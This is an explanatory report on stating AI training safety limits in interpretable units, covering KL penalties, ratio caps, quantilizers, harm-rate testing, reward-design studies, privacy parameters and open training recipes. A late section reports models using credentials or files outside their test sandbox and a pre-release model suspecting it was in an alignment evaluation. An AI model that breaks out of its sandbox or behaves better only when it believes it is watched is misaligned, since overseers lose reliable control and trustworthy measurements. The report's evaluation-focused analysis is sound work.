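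Another experiment shows more directly how a risk tolerance can replace trial and error. On a two-dimensional search problem with the tolerance α set to 0.4, a standard method broke the constraint more than 40% of the time at all three settings the researchers tried. With the cap, it broke the constraint well under 40% of the time at all three and found solutions that were about as good or better.

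### Ratio caps and KL budgets

A cap on the final likelihood ratio limits rare harm far more tightly than a KL budget does. With a cap of 100, no response can become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, so a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most one in 10,000. This cap also keeps the KL divergence at or below ln 100, or 4.61 nats, but a KL budget of 4.61 nats alone would allow the same event to happen up to 38% of the time.

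| Cap on the final ratio | Highest rate of a one-in-a-million event | Highest KL divergence under the cap | Highest rate with a KL budget of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in a million | 0.69 nats | 6.8% |
| 10 | 10 in a million | 2.30 nats | 20% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.61 nats | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 nats | 55% |

The cap limits good responses as much as harmful ones. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy with a cap of 100 can solve it at most 10% of the time. The cap also has to apply to the whole response, because a cap of 2 on each token would let a 20-token phrase become about a million times as likely.

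An earlier form of the idea is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top 1%, say. Each of those actions becomes 100 times as likely as before, and all the others become impossible. If c(y) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

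Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ 100 · Σ π₀(y) · c(y).

The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the base distribution, or at most 10 times if the quantilizer picks from the top 10%. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. Best-of-n sampling has a similar property, because picking the best of 100 responses can't make any response more than 100 times as likely.

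This bound holds even if nobody has defined or measured the cost. MIRI gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A person would almost never do this, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either, even if its designers never thought to forbid it. Seldonian algorithms and Conformal Policy Control give no such guarantee for harms that nobody has measured.

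The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so it is useful only if that harm is very low. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer picks from the top 10% at each of six steps, some six-step plans can be a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Guarantee | What must already be safe | Harms covered |
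|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm | With probability 1 − δ, average harm is within the limit | Whatever the developer uses if there is no solution | Harms that somebody scores |
| Conformal Policy Control | Average harm is at most α, plus an error term | The starting policy, with a harm rate of at most α | Harms that somebody scores |
| Quantilizer with a ratio of 100 | Expected harm is at most 100 times the base rate | The base distribution, with harm 100 times below the acceptable level | Any harm |

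A Seldonian guarantee limits how often the algorithm goes wrong, but not how badly. With a harm limit of 5% and δ = 0.05, one run in twenty could return a policy that always does harm. Conformal Policy Control averages harm over runs as well as responses. At α = 5%, it would also permit one run in twenty to be harmful every time, but only if the other nineteen did no harm. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions than about a whole population. A chatbot could meet a 1% tolerance overall while harming a much larger share of patients with a rare disease.

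The guarantees for scored harms also assume that conditions stay the same. Suppose 1% of prompts are hostile, and a chatbot gives harmful answers to 5% of those and to no others. Its overall harm rate is 1 in 2,000. If attackers find the chatbot and hostile prompts rise to 20%, the harm rate rises to 1 in 100, even though the model hasn't changed. The HC-RLHF researchers warn about shifts like this, and Chittepu and colleagues note that LARA's multiplier may be wrong if the prompts used to set it differ from those in real use. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for shifts and recalibrating when they occur.

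### What small probabilities cost to check

All these methods require a known harm rate, and low rates take many trials to establish. If harm occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/n.

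| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Even if people labeled every response to HC-RLHF's 4,000 held-out prompts and found none harmful, the lowest harm rate they could rule out would be about 1 in 1,300.

A model that meets a limit can still fail a test of that limit. Suppose a developer requires 30,000 trials without a failure, to show that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000. A model with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 is twice as safe as it needs to be, but it would pass only 22% of the time. A model would need a true rate of about 1 in 600,000 to pass 95% of the time.

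These figures also hold only if the trials are independent and the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses half of the failures, the test needs twice as many trials. Asking 300 questions 100 times each gives 30,000 responses but reveals little about other questions.

Conformal Policy Control needs more records the further the new policy departs from the safe one. Even if the calibration data contain no harm, the imaginary worst case adds about r/n to the estimate, where r is the highest ratio after rescaling and n is the number of records. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and a ratio of 100, the method needs about a million records. Testing the new policy directly would take only 30,000 trials, but the records come from the safe policy, so a company that already runs one may be able to collect them from ordinary use without exposing anyone to an untested model.

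## Do people set and read safety settings better in familiar units?

Checking a low harm rate takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if familiar units help people choose better settings or understand other people's. Little of the evidence on this question concerns limits on AI training. Some comes from research on reward functions, and the rest comes from data privacy, where researchers have long struggled to explain a number that few people can interpret.

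### Converting a penalty into kilometers

A developer can keep a penalty coefficient and still find out what it means in familiar terms. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, convert a collision penalty into kilometers per collision by comparing three outcomes: the car finishes its trip, crashes halfway, or stays parked. If the reward function ranks finishing above parking and parking above crashing, there is some chance of finishing, p, at which driving and staying parked score equally well:

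parked = p · finished + (1 − p) · crashed.

This p is the indifference point. Suppose a finished trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −90. Then 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), so p is 0.9, and the car breaks even at nine finished trips for every crash. The trip that ends in a crash adds another half a trip, so

km per collision = ( p/(1 − p) + 0.5 ) × route length.

On a 10 km route, that is 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per collision. A car that crashes less often than this scores better by driving than by staying parked. Hardly anyone could tell whether a penalty of −90 is severe, but most drivers would be horrified by a collision every 95 km.

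The developer can also use the formula to work out the crash score from a target distance per collision. Requiring 2,000 km per collision on the same route would mean scoring a crash at −1,995. The route length matters as much as the points, since the original scores would imply only 9.5 km per collision on a 1 km route.

### Reward functions that prefer a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. They could test the reward functions from nine of the ten this way. Under seven of those nine, a crash halfway through the trip scored higher than staying parked, so driving was the better choice even if every trip ended in such a crash. The table shows one of those seven, one of the two that passed this first test, and the invented example.

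| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Finish | Route | Break-even distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | −90 | 0 | 10 | 10 km | 95 km |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.02 km | 0.11 km |
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 1 km | None, because a crash beats parking |

The CARLA function gives 1 point for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which the car regains by moving a fiftieth of a millimeter. The car still scores higher by finishing than by crashing, so training can produce a car that usually arrives, but very little of its incentive to avoid a crash comes from the damage penalty.

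Even the strictest of the nine functions, from a paper on driving through crowds, breaks even at about 1 km per collision. It subtracts 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) points for hitting someone or something, which is about 2,300 points at the car's average speed. That penalty sounds severe, but Knox and colleagues estimate that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still break even under this function.

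The human figure is a rough estimate. Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for the age group and multiplied the risk by 37, an estimate of the effect of alcohol. They also had to assume speeds and some route lengths, using 1 km where a paper gave too little information. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, and they say real-world standards shouldn't be applied to it. They expect the overall result to hold under other reasonable assumptions, which is plausible because the gap is 2,000-fold.

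The calculation also ignores discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds into a trip counts for only 5% of its stated penalty. The calculation therefore describes the reward function as written, which may differ from what the algorithm optimizes.

Knox and colleagues accept that a severe collision penalty can teach a car to stay parked if it hasn't yet learned to drive. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. An adjustable multiplier can do something similar.

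A big advantage of this method for an auditor is that it requires no retraining. Anyone with the full reward function and a typical route can do the arithmetic in a few minutes, even for a system trained years ago. Getting the full reward function may be harder. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its rewards, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, and Knox and colleagues had to ask the other papers' authors for the missing details.

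The same arithmetic should work for any system with a safe default, such as a chatbot that can refuse. If a helpful answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −4, answering and refusing have the same average score when one answer in five is harmful. Above that threshold, refusing scores higher. To lower the threshold to one in 1,000, a harmful answer would have to score −999. A drift penalty would complicate the calculation. The trained model could be much safer or much more dangerous than the threshold suggests, so an auditor would still have to test it.

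### How experts choose weights

The flaws in published reward functions suggest that experts are bad at choosing weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how experts choose them. They watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, spend an hour on a small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be free of hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

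Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have rewarded the goal directly, giving 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from that. Almost all (97%) added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted rewards that would have led even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in some layouts.

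One participant gave 0.3 points for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy was then to stand by the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) similarly ranked the four conditions from best to worst and scored them accordingly. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time, so a small reward collected at every step may outweigh a large one that is harder to get.

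Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one training setup. Of the 22 who tried several sets of rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had tried another set that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 sets of rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking almost unrelated to the first (a rank correlation of 0.07).

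This is good evidence that people struggle to turn a clear goal into weights. The participants knew what outcome they wanted, and about half of them still got the weights wrong. Constrained training automates part of the step from goal to weights. But no group in the study set a limit instead, so we can't tell from it whether people would choose limits any better. Roy and colleagues had to adjust their limits too. The study also used a single toy task, where the weights had more to do with progress than with harm.

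### Reading a privacy setting

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics. Including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller value of the parameter ε gives stronger protection.

In differential privacy, ε is the logarithm of a cap on a probability ratio, much like the cap in Conformal Policy Control. It is already an exactly defined limit, yet most people can't interpret it. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a paper on putting the method into practice, calls it meaningless to tell people the value of ε without explaining how to interpret it. The same could be said of a KL budget in nats.

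In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested whether odds would work better. They asked 963 American adults to imagine that their employer was surveying staff about their manager. In the scenario, the participant wants to complain, and the manager knows that everyone else on the team is happy. The company adds noise to the number of complaints before the manager sees it, but the manager may still guess who complained and retaliate.

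The researchers converted ε into the number of possible reports, out of 100, that would lead the manager to suspect the participant of complaining. The manager suspects this if the reported number is above 0.5. With standard noise, the probability of this is 1 − ½ · e^(−ε/2) if the participant complains and ½ · e^(−ε/2) otherwise.

| ε | Largest factor by which a result's probability can change | Reports that raise suspicion if you don't complain | Reports that raise suspicion if you do |
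|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 |
| 4 | 55 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 |

One group of participants read these odds as text, and a second group also saw them as a grid of icons. A third group saw five examples of the numbers the manager might receive if the participant complained and five if the participant didn't. One comparison group read about a survey with no privacy protection, and another read an existing explanation of differential privacy that doesn't mention ε.

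Two true-or-false questions tested whether participants understood the risk. One asked whether complaining would make the manager more than twice as likely to suspect them. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as high for people who read the text as for those who saw the sample reports, and 7.6 times as high for people who saw the icons. People who saw the icons also did better than those who read about the survey with no protection, where the risk was simple and certain.

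These are large effects in a large sample, but the test was fairly easy. Someone who sees "39 in 100" and "61 in 100" can answer both questions by comparing the numbers, without understanding that the odds are calculated on the assumption that the manager knows how everyone else will answer. The study also had no group that saw only the value of ε, so it shows that odds work better than sample reports but doesn't test whether they work better than ε itself.

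*From Theory to Comprehension* (Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch, 2024) came closer to that comparison, though it wasn't a replication. It described a school that lets parents query a database of students' answers about drug use. One group read the mathematical definition in words, with ε converted into a factor such as "three times". A second group read a percentage risk that somebody could work out a student's true answer. The third read about a procedure that randomly replaces some true answers with false ones, and the chance that a stored answer is true.

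The second and third explanations both led to better understanding than the definition. Participants found k-anonymity even easier to understand. This older method makes each person's record identical to those of at least k − 1 others. Its setting is a count of people, so k = 4 means that someone who finds your group has a one-in-four chance of picking your record. This fits the idea that people understand a setting best when they can picture what it counts. However, k-anonymity gives weaker protection.

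### Choosing a privacy setting

In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) asked people to choose ε. They recruited 100 people with a background in computing or mathematics, taught them the basics and kept the 56 who passed a quiz. Participants used a slider to set ε between 0.5 and 5 for two queries about a census dataset, aiming to protect privacy while keeping the answers as accurate as possible.

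All 56 participants saw how accurate the answers would be at each setting, and 27 of them also saw how widely the risk of disclosure varied among the people in the dataset. On both queries, 19 of those 27 chose either 1.5 or 2, while the other 29 scattered their choices along the slider. Previous knowledge of differential privacy made little difference, as even people who knew about it made scattered choices without the risk display.

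The display clearly influenced people, but their agreement doesn't prove that they chose well. The range of risks was much narrower at 1.5 and 2 than at higher settings, so most participants may have followed the same visual cue. When Zhu and Castro Fernandez showed another 20 people the same risks as histograms, eight chose between 3.5 and 4.5 on one query. The researchers had also invented the risk score, so it was unfamiliar to participants. The study is therefore better evidence for showing people the consequences of each setting than for using familiar units.

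Misreading the results may be a bigger problem than choosing the wrong setting. *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) describes a program that lets analysts spend a privacy budget in stages, looking at noisy results before deciding where to spend more. Analysts got more than half of the possible benefit from dividing the budget well. They lost more by misinterpreting the results than by misallocating the budget.

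The research on differential privacy also has gaps. *SoK* (Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of how well people use or understand the method. All the participants came from the United States or Europe, and the studies of software tools had no more than 24 participants each.

### Unearned confidence

A familiar unit could also do harm by making people trust a setting they don't understand. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' study, the sample reports were the most concrete of the three explanations and the least understood, yet they made people the most willing to share their honest opinion. Compared with the explanation that left out ε, the sample reports nearly quadrupled the odds of sharing, while the two odds-based versions roughly doubled them.

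People who saw the sample reports may have shared despite being confused, rather than because they were overconfident. They were less likely to feel they had enough information than people who read about the survey with no protection. Reassuringly, participants paid some attention to the strength of the protection, as the odds of sharing fell by about 19% for each one-point rise in ε.

How well people think they understand is a poor guide to how well they actually understand. The odds-based explanations did not make people feel they understood the protection better than the explanation without ε did. Participants with better numeracy scored higher on the test, but men and people with better internet skills were more likely to feel they understood. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) report in *Models Matter* that existing explanations of differential privacy still give people inaccurate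 expectations, partly because the protection depends on how an organization deploys it.

People can misread even simple ratios. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people may think 1 in 10 is less likely than 10 in 100 because the numbers are smaller. A harm limit of 1 in 500 could likewise seem stricter than an equal limit of 20 in 10,000. The usual advice is to give every ratio the same denominator, and icons can help people who are less comfortable with numbers.

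A percentage can also hide the assumptions behind it. In Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues' conversion, an ε of 1.1 gives a 75% risk of revealing someone's answer if there are two possible answers, but only 10% if there are 28. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) suggests choosing ε by limiting how much taking part can raise the odds of exposure, for example threefold. Tripling the odds raises a 50% chance to 75%, but a 1% chance to only about 3%. A reader who isn't told the starting chance could easily worry too much or too little.

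Self-driving cars have a similar problem. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance a car drives before its autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. The unit is easy to understand, but Knox and colleagues note that it doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how bad the accident would have been. A nervous safety driver who takes over often makes the car look worse on this measure while preventing collisions. Reporting miles per collision as well would be more informative than reporting either measure alone.

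Money is the most familiar unit, and Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a reward function in dollars, which would remove the need for weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20, a reward function using these values would break even at one death per 580,000 trips. Many people who would accept the dollar figures might still object to that death rate, so a developer would do well to show both.

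People are probably more likely to place unearned confidence in AI harm rates than in ε. The guarantee behind ε is mathematical and holds for any dataset if the software works correctly. A claim that at most one in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers is harmful depends on the prompts used and on who judged the answers, and readers can't learn either from the number alone.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies asked people to choose or audit an AI training limit expressed in different units. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap if the researchers first trained a set of small language models at many different settings and measured how often each gave harmful answers. Participants could then see the result of any choice immediately.

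Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four units: a penalty coefficient, nats per response, an average cost score or harmful answers per 10,000. A fifth group would see the penalty coefficient along with its break-even harm rate, calculated by Knox and colleagues' method. If that group did as well as the one using harmful answers per 10,000, developers could get much of the benefit by translating the coefficients they already use into break-even harm rates.

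In the first task, participants would play the developer. They would receive a written requirement, such as "as helpful as possible, with no more than 10 harmful answers in 10,000", and a few attempts to meet it. The researchers would record how close each person came and how many attempts it took. Some requirements would describe consequences instead of a harm rate, such as how many patients a hospital could accept a chatbot misleading each year, so that the task isn't trivial for the harm-rate group.

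In the second task, participants would act as auditors. They would see the settings of two models, say which was safer, predict how many harmful answers each would give, and state how confident they were. Some pairs would contain a trap, such as a developer who had multiplied all the rewards by ten without changing the coefficient, or who had used a judge that misses half of the harmful answers. The familiar unit should help participants avoid the first trap, but it could well make them more likely to miss the second, because a plain harm rate gives them little reason to ask about the judge.

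If each participant judged only one pair, the researchers would need about 150 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% correct. Each group would be five times the size of Booth and colleagues' whole study. Asking each person to judge many pairs would reduce the number needed, which matters because auditors and developers are much harder to recruit than members of the public.

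## Can auditors and rival developers compare settings?

Auditors can compare two safety settings only if developers publish them or outsiders can measure them. Even developers who release their models openly rarely say how far training moved the model. If they publish a figure, it is usually the KL coefficient, which is hard to compare between runs.

### What open recipes publish

Two 2025 recipes for training with GRPO used penalty coefficients that differed by a factor of 100. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives 0.1 for a model with 32 billion parameters, while *DeepSeek-R1* gives 0.001.

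Other developers dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls it unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), about the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, argues that models trained with GRPO drift substantially even with the penalty, so keeping a copy of the reference model isn't worth the computing power it takes. By the end of the year, *Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute that had used 0.1, described leaving the penalty out as common practice.

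*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that mathematics can do best with a weak penalty or none. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026), on a model that analyzes short videos, switched the penalty off but still measured how far the model drifted.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Estimator and placement | Reference policy | Drift reported with the settings |
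|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | k3, in the loss | Latest policy, replaced every 400 steps | No |
| *DAPO* | None | None | None | No |
| *Magistral* | None | None | None | No |
| *Olmo 3* | None | None | None | No |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject | Corrected k3, in the loss | A separate reference policy | No |
| *Leum-VL Technical Report* | None | None | Used only to measure drift | Below 0.3 over 150 steps |

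The table gives its only drift figure, 0.3, without a unit. If the figure is in nats per response, the model drifted less than it would by picking the best of three responses. If it is in nats per token, the model drifted about as far as the models whose helpfulness nearly collapsed in Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiments. The team presumably measured drift from the model after supervised fine-tuning. If so, the figure excludes any earlier drift from the public Qwen model they started with.

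An auditor who copied numbers from even a complete settings file could easily report a restraint that was never applied. verl's *Config Explanation*, the manual for the open-source training library that the DAPO team used, shows a default coefficient of 0.001 for a KL penalty in the loss, but a separate switch leaves that penalty off by default. The sample file also shows a target KL of 0.1, but its controller is set to "fixed", which doesn't use a target. For a penalty in the reward, the sample file gives a coefficient of 0.005, while the explanation below it gives a default of 0.001.

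verl loads the reference model only if one of the two KL penalties is on. A team that drops the penalty therefore also loses the most convenient way to measure drift, which may be one reason why so few recipes report it.

### Equal coefficients, unequal restraint

A coefficient of 0.001 can mean different things even within one training run. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore has no effect, which removes the reward-scale problem. But the standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt, so the amount of reward needed to offset a given amount of drift varies too.

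DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per prompt, then subtracted the group's mean reward from each reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If eight of the 16 are correct, each correct answer counts for 1 point after the division. If only one is correct, it counts for 3.9 points. The penalty per nat stays the same, so relative to the reward it is about a quarter as strong on the harder prompt. *Olmo 3* leaves out the division, so a coefficient copied from DeepSeek's recipe would have a different effect there, and the penalty's relative strength would again depend on the scale of the rewards.

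The penalty's strength also depends on the estimator. DeepSeek-R1's penalty pulls the model back in proportion to the probability ratio, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence depends on the ratio's logarithm, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out. Suppose the model picks a token that is 1,000 times as likely under the reference policy. At the start of an update, R1's penalty pulls that token's log-probability up with a strength of 999β. DeepSeek-V3.2 multiplies the estimator by the ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the response, which reduces the pull to β · ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. DeepSeek made this correction because the large pulls added noise and made training unstable. With the same β, R1's penalty would pull about 145 times as hard on this token as V3.2's.

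A coefficient's effect also depends on the reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with GRPO as a baseline and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.04. It measured drift from the policy that had just generated the responses, so the penalty limited drift in each round of updates but not total drift. A coefficient of 0.001 with a fixed reference could well keep a model closer to its starting point.

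*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 and, in most cases, a fixed reference. It describes runs in which reward and drift rise steadily while performance on held-out tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. DeepSeek's recipe for R1 meets the minimum but replaces the reference. A minimum like this is a sensible starting point for someone with a similar setup, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a safety standard.

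### Zero penalty, limited drift

Zero is the only coefficient that means the same thing in every run, which is that there is no penalty. It doesn't show how far the model moved, because developers have other ways to restrain training.

Clipping removes the incentive to make a token more likely once its probability has risen by a set factor within an update. *DAPO* uses no KL penalty and sets this factor at 1.28. DeepSeek used a KL penalty in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 and set the factor at 11, a much looser limit.

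Another way to limit drift is to stop training early. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead the model to exploit the reward. This limit may have mattered more than the KL penalty, but comparing coefficients wouldn't reveal it. The Leum-VL team trained for only 150 steps, with a low learning rate and one update per batch, so it isn't surprising that they measured little drift.

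Reinforcement learning itself also somewhat limits how much a model changes. The model learns from its own responses, which Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both link to low forgetting. With GRPO, a prompt also stops contributing to training once all the responses to it earn the same reward, for example when they are all correct, because none then differs from the average.

The amount of training can vary widely while the coefficient stays at zero, as it did for two versions of Olmo 3. The institute trained the first version of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

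| Test score | Olmo 3, 750 steps | Olmo 3.1, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Following unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval) | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The extra training produced large differences, and the safety score improved. An auditor who knew only that both models were trained without a KL penalty could not have predicted this.

Evidence is mixed on whether dropping the penalty is safe. *Olmo 3* reports that removing it caused neither instability nor over-optimization. But in *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO collapsed without the penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task. The argument in *DAPO* suggests that a penalty may get in the way if good reasoning requires a lot of drift, but it doesn't show that the drift is harmless. The DAPO training run did have some protection, because a program checked each mathematics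 answer, which leaves less to exploit than a learned reward model does.

### What outsiders can measure

If the weights of a model and its starting model are both public, anyone with enough computing power can estimate the drift between them by sampling responses, as training programs do. They need to turn off any sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens. If the estimates for single responses typically vary by 10 nats, 1,000 responses give an average accurate to within about 0.6 nats. The result applies only to the chosen prompts, so an auditor would want separate figures for ordinary and harmful requests.

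Outsiders can measure the total drift of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek kept replacing the reference, because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly on a base model with public weights and released the result. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute released the models from each stage of training, so outsiders can measure the drift stage by stage. Mistral released the smaller Magistral model but not the larger one, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone.

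Nobody can work out the penalty coefficient, β, by testing the finished model. Under ideal training, multiplying both the rewards and β by ten produces an identical model, so no test can distinguish the two settings. Real training rarely reaches the ideal policy, which makes inferring β even less reliable.

| Access | Coefficient | Drift | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, public starting model | Only if published | Measurable | Measurable |
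| Open weights, secret starting model | Only if published | Not measurable | Measurable |
| Closed model, text answers only | Only if published | Not measurable | Measurable |
| Full access inside the company | Available | Measurable if the company kept the starting model | Measurable |

The last column gives the strongest practical reason to state limits as rates of harm. An outsider can put the same prompts to any two models and have the same judge score the answers, without knowing how either company trained its model. The test may still miss rare harms, and a company can restrict who runs it.

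Unlike auditors, who want to check a result, rival developers want to reproduce it. The DAPO team's first attempt with standard GRPO scored 30 on a mathematics competition, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's model of the same size. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. They closed the gap by changing the clipping, sampling, loss and treatment of overlong answers, and published their code and data. Published code helps a rival much more than a coefficient alone, because it shows what each coefficient multiplies.

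### What the Transparency Index asks

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall is partly because the researchers made several of the index's questions stricter and added four companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives the new companies' scores as 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies therefore averaged about 49. But the fall also reflects a real drop in transparency, since companies stopped disclosing some facts they had previously published, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

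Several questions concern training after the initial stage. They ask whether a company discloses:

- all the stages of development and the objective of each
- the safety measures it applied during this later training, and how well they worked
- enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the tests of those measures
- its risk thresholds
- code for training and running the model.

The short definitions of these questions don't mention KL coefficients, drift budgets or cost limits. A company could probably satisfy the question about objectives by describing them clearly without giving any numbers. The question about risk thresholds covers only whether the company discloses them, so a lax threshold should earn the same point as a strict one.

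A developer can publish its training settings and still score low on general transparency. Stanford CRFM (2025) scored DeepSeek on R1 and gave it only 32 points overall, although the company published R1's coefficient, estimator, clipping range and reference schedule. The index also covers data, energy, labor and use, so auditors can't infer from the total score whether training settings are available.

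### Stated limits and measured rates

Developers often publish how frequently a finished model misbehaves. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

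These rates are easy to understand, and the improvement on Mythos 5 is large. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means much less, because an evaluator would need roughly 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting it.

A reader also can't tell from these percentages what rate would have been too high. If the maximum allowed rate were 5%, two of the three models would pass, but at 1% all three would fail. Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low, but that rating is a judgment about all the evidence and doesn't set a numerical limit for this test.

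Announcing a limit before testing gives a developer a standard it can fail, which prevents it from publishing only a rate afterwards and deciding then what counts as good. Ramirez and colleagues' case for stated limits therefore applies here, regardless of how Anthropic trained the model.

A stated limit would need to specify the test as well as the number. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a low rate measured in testing may not hold in ordinary use. Outsiders also need to know how the developer ran the test. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish risk results with too little detail for others to reproduce them.

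### The privacy precedent

Differential privacy has a shared setting with an exact mathematical definition, which AI training lacks. Experience with it suggests that a shared unit is only a first step toward comparing settings.

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed people who had used the method and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public registry where organizations would record their choices, so that others could learn from and question them.

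Progress has been slow. Six years later, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a prototype registry and filled it with descriptions of 21 real deployments. The 16 practitioners who tried it were enthusiastic but worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public. AI companies would probably have the same worries, with more money at stake.

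A registry of ε values alone would mislead people. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) that the same ε can give unequal protection, depending partly on whether the guarantee covers a person or a single record. Suppose a hospital protects each visit with ε = 0.1, which lets one visit change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. For a patient with 30 visits, the combined ε can reach 3, which allows a factor of about 20. A hospital that protected each patient with ε = 0.1 would publish the same number but offer far more protection. Protection also depends on who sees the data before the noise is added.

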